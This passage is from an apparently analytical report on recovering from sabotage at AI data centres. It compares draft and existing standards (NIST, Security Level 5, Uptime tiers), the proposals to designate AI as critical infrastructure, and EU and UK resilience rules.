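Evidence also becomes less reliable as a facility changes. Guo and Tomlinson object that traditional audits capture a single moment, while an AI data centre changes all the time, and they call for continuous automated logging. This works well for permissions, which a program can check every hour. But somebody still has to restore a backup to know that it works, and a restore test done before the last major change to the storage system is weak evidence that backups work now.

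### What current standards require

Assessors normally measure a facility against a standard, but no finished standard covers recovery from sabotage at AI data centres. The documents that come closest each leave out different parts of the subject.

| Document | What it covers | What it asks for on recovery | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-239 (draft, July 2026) | The computing environment | Tolerance of faults, with checkpoints and redundant hardware | Power, cooling, the site, and attacks on recovery itself |
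| Security Level 5 (draft, March 2026) | AI laboratories facing the most capable states | Availability, as a general aim | Backup and contingency planning |
| Gap analysis (February 2026) | Existing standards, applied to training sites | Strong protection of checkpoints, and plans for long recoveries | It recommends measures but is not a standard |
| Uptime Institute's tiers | Power and cooling | Maintenance without a shutdown, or survival of a fault | Data, accounts and deliberate attack |

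Guo and Tomlinson, who wrote the first of these for NIST, treat recovery mainly as a response to faults. They describe a robust system as one that hides disk failures from users and recomputes only the part of a training step that a broken machine lost. These methods are useful and save a lot of machine time, but they assume that no one has tampered with the surviving machines and copies. Elsewhere in the draft, they warn of sabotage by insiders but don't consider what would happen if an insider attacked the checkpoints. The draft is voluntary, and they took comments on it until 25 September 2026, so the final version may differ.

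The missing half may come from related work. NIST's (2026) agenda for a workshop on AI data centre security lists talks on a framework for a complete standard and on a separate RAND standard for a lower security level. But progress has been slow. The US government's AI Action Plan called for high-security data centre standards in July 2025, and American Security Project noted eleven months later that they had still not appeared.

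The Security Level 5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues lists availability as one of three objectives, beside confidentiality and integrity, but most of its detailed requirements protect secrets, and some make availability harder to achieve. For example, traffic between sites has to pass through two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. If each device works 99.9% of the time, the link works only 99.8% of the time and is down for 17.5 hours a year, instead of 8.8 with a single device. The draft lists spare capacity for these devices as an open question, along with how to separate the power, cooling and fire systems of different secure areas.

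Restoring a model at another site would also be slower under this draft, because large transfers of weights have to travel on encrypted drives. At least two fully vetted people must be present in the secure areas at all times, and they must escort any repair crew. An operator that adopts these rules should therefore rehearse an emergency repair under them. Certification is also weak, because the company's own security chief or site security manager accredits the facility. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether that provides meaningful assurance. For recovery, it probably does not unless an outsider watches the tests.

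The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre that one company owns and uses to train frontier models. It mainly found that the standards were not designed for AI training, although many of their controls still apply. In particular, it says that the standards don't sufficiently cover the integrity of checkpoints or access to them, and that laboratories have to improvise controls without a consistent basis for assessing them. It recommends starting with NIST's catalogue of controls for high-impact systems and adding what AI requires.

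NIST's high-impact control set is probably the best starting point available today. It includes the contingency controls that the Security Level 5 draft omits, such as regularly testing the recovery plan, restoring a sample of backups, and keeping critical copies in a separate place. It does not include two-person approval for deleting backups, which NIST's catalogue lists as optional. An operator worried about sabotage should add that requirement.

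The Uptime Institute's four tiers are older and narrower. Tier I is a basic site, Tier II has some spare equipment, Tier III can be maintained without shutting down, and Tier IV keeps running through any single equipment failure. Uptime treats a site's own generators as the main supply and the grid as a cheaper alternative, so accelerators without backup generators, like those in Microsoft's Atlanta design, would be unlikely to meet Tier III. Uptime certifies designs, finished buildings and operations separately, so an assessor should ask which certificate the facility has. A design certificate doesn't show how the facility was actually built. Even a Tier IV site has limited protection against sabotage, because a saboteur can cause more than one failure.

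### Designating AI as critical infrastructure

The United States recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and water, each with a lead federal agency. AI data centres are not one of them. The American Security Project wants to make them the 17th, with CISA as the lead agency. It argues that they now fall under several sectors with different agencies, so nobody is responsible for leading a national response to an attack on them. ARI would also include AI models, chip manufacture and the services that deliver AI to users.

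CISA has proposed four criteria for a new sector: its assets must share a function, its disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must fail to manage the risk, and coordination must bring a real benefit. The case is most uneven on the second criterion. Losing inference that hospitals or the armed forces rely on could be debilitating, but losing a training run mainly hurts its owner. A sector limited to important inference sites would meet the criteria more easily than ARI's version.

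For recovery, the fourth criterion is the most promising. A lead agency could collect reports of intrusions that owners now keep to themselves, arrange shared spare transformers, and settle in advance who gets diesel first in a regional blackout. No single operator can do these things. The legal basis for sharing information is uncertain. The 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share threat data lapsed in September 2025 and has been extended only temporarily, until 30 September 2026 according to American Security Project.

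The main objection is that designating AI as critical infrastructure may achieve little. Energy and water have been designated for years, and Chinese intruders still got into both. It is also unclear how much power a lead agency would have. American Security Project says such agencies can set minimum security requirements, but ARI asks Congress to grant that power for AI, which suggests that designation alone would not provide it. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) notes that choosing the agency could also be difficult because the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy. Advocates of space systems and the bioeconomy have sought the same status without success.

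Binding rules would have drawbacks. In a study of security rules for AI developers, RAND warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation, keep out small firms and harm American competitiveness. This warning applies more to rules that prescribe particular equipment than to a duty to restore a backup once a year and report the result. Imposing that duty only on sites that serve critical customers seems easier to defend than creating a full new sector or keeping the present arrangement.

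### Rules in the EU and the UK

The EU already has such duties for some operators. Its NIS 2 Directive, which member states had to put into national law by October 2024, covers cloud companies and data centre service providers. These companies must manage risks from all hazards, including physical ones, and plan for backup and disaster recovery. They must send a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. A 2024 implementing regulation adds requirements that cover much of the assessor's list. Operators must keep backups off the network of the system they protect and far enough away to survive a disaster at the main site. They must also regularly test recovery from those backups and document the results.

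The directive has a large exception, because its definition of a data centre service leaves out data centres that companies own and run for their own purposes. A developer that trains models in its own building and sells no computing to others may therefore be exempt from these duties at that site. The EU's AI Act partly fills the gap by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. However, the Act sets no recovery time and doesn't mention restore tests.

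Banks face some of the strictest testing rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms selected by regulators to test their live systems against realistic simulated attacks at least every three years. These tests can include the firms' outside technology suppliers, so an AI facility that serves a large bank could be included.

The UK designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The designation brought a dedicated government team, priority access to the security agencies and help with coordinating the emergency services, which might shorten the wait for permission to restore power after a fire like the one in the UAE. It created no legal duties. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would impose them on data centres of at least 1 megawatt,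 or at least 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner. Almost any large cluster exceeds 10 megawatts, so the bill, unlike the EU's directive, would cover a developer's private training site. Many of its detailed duties depend on further regulations, so a British operator has to check which are in force before relying on the bill as a standard.
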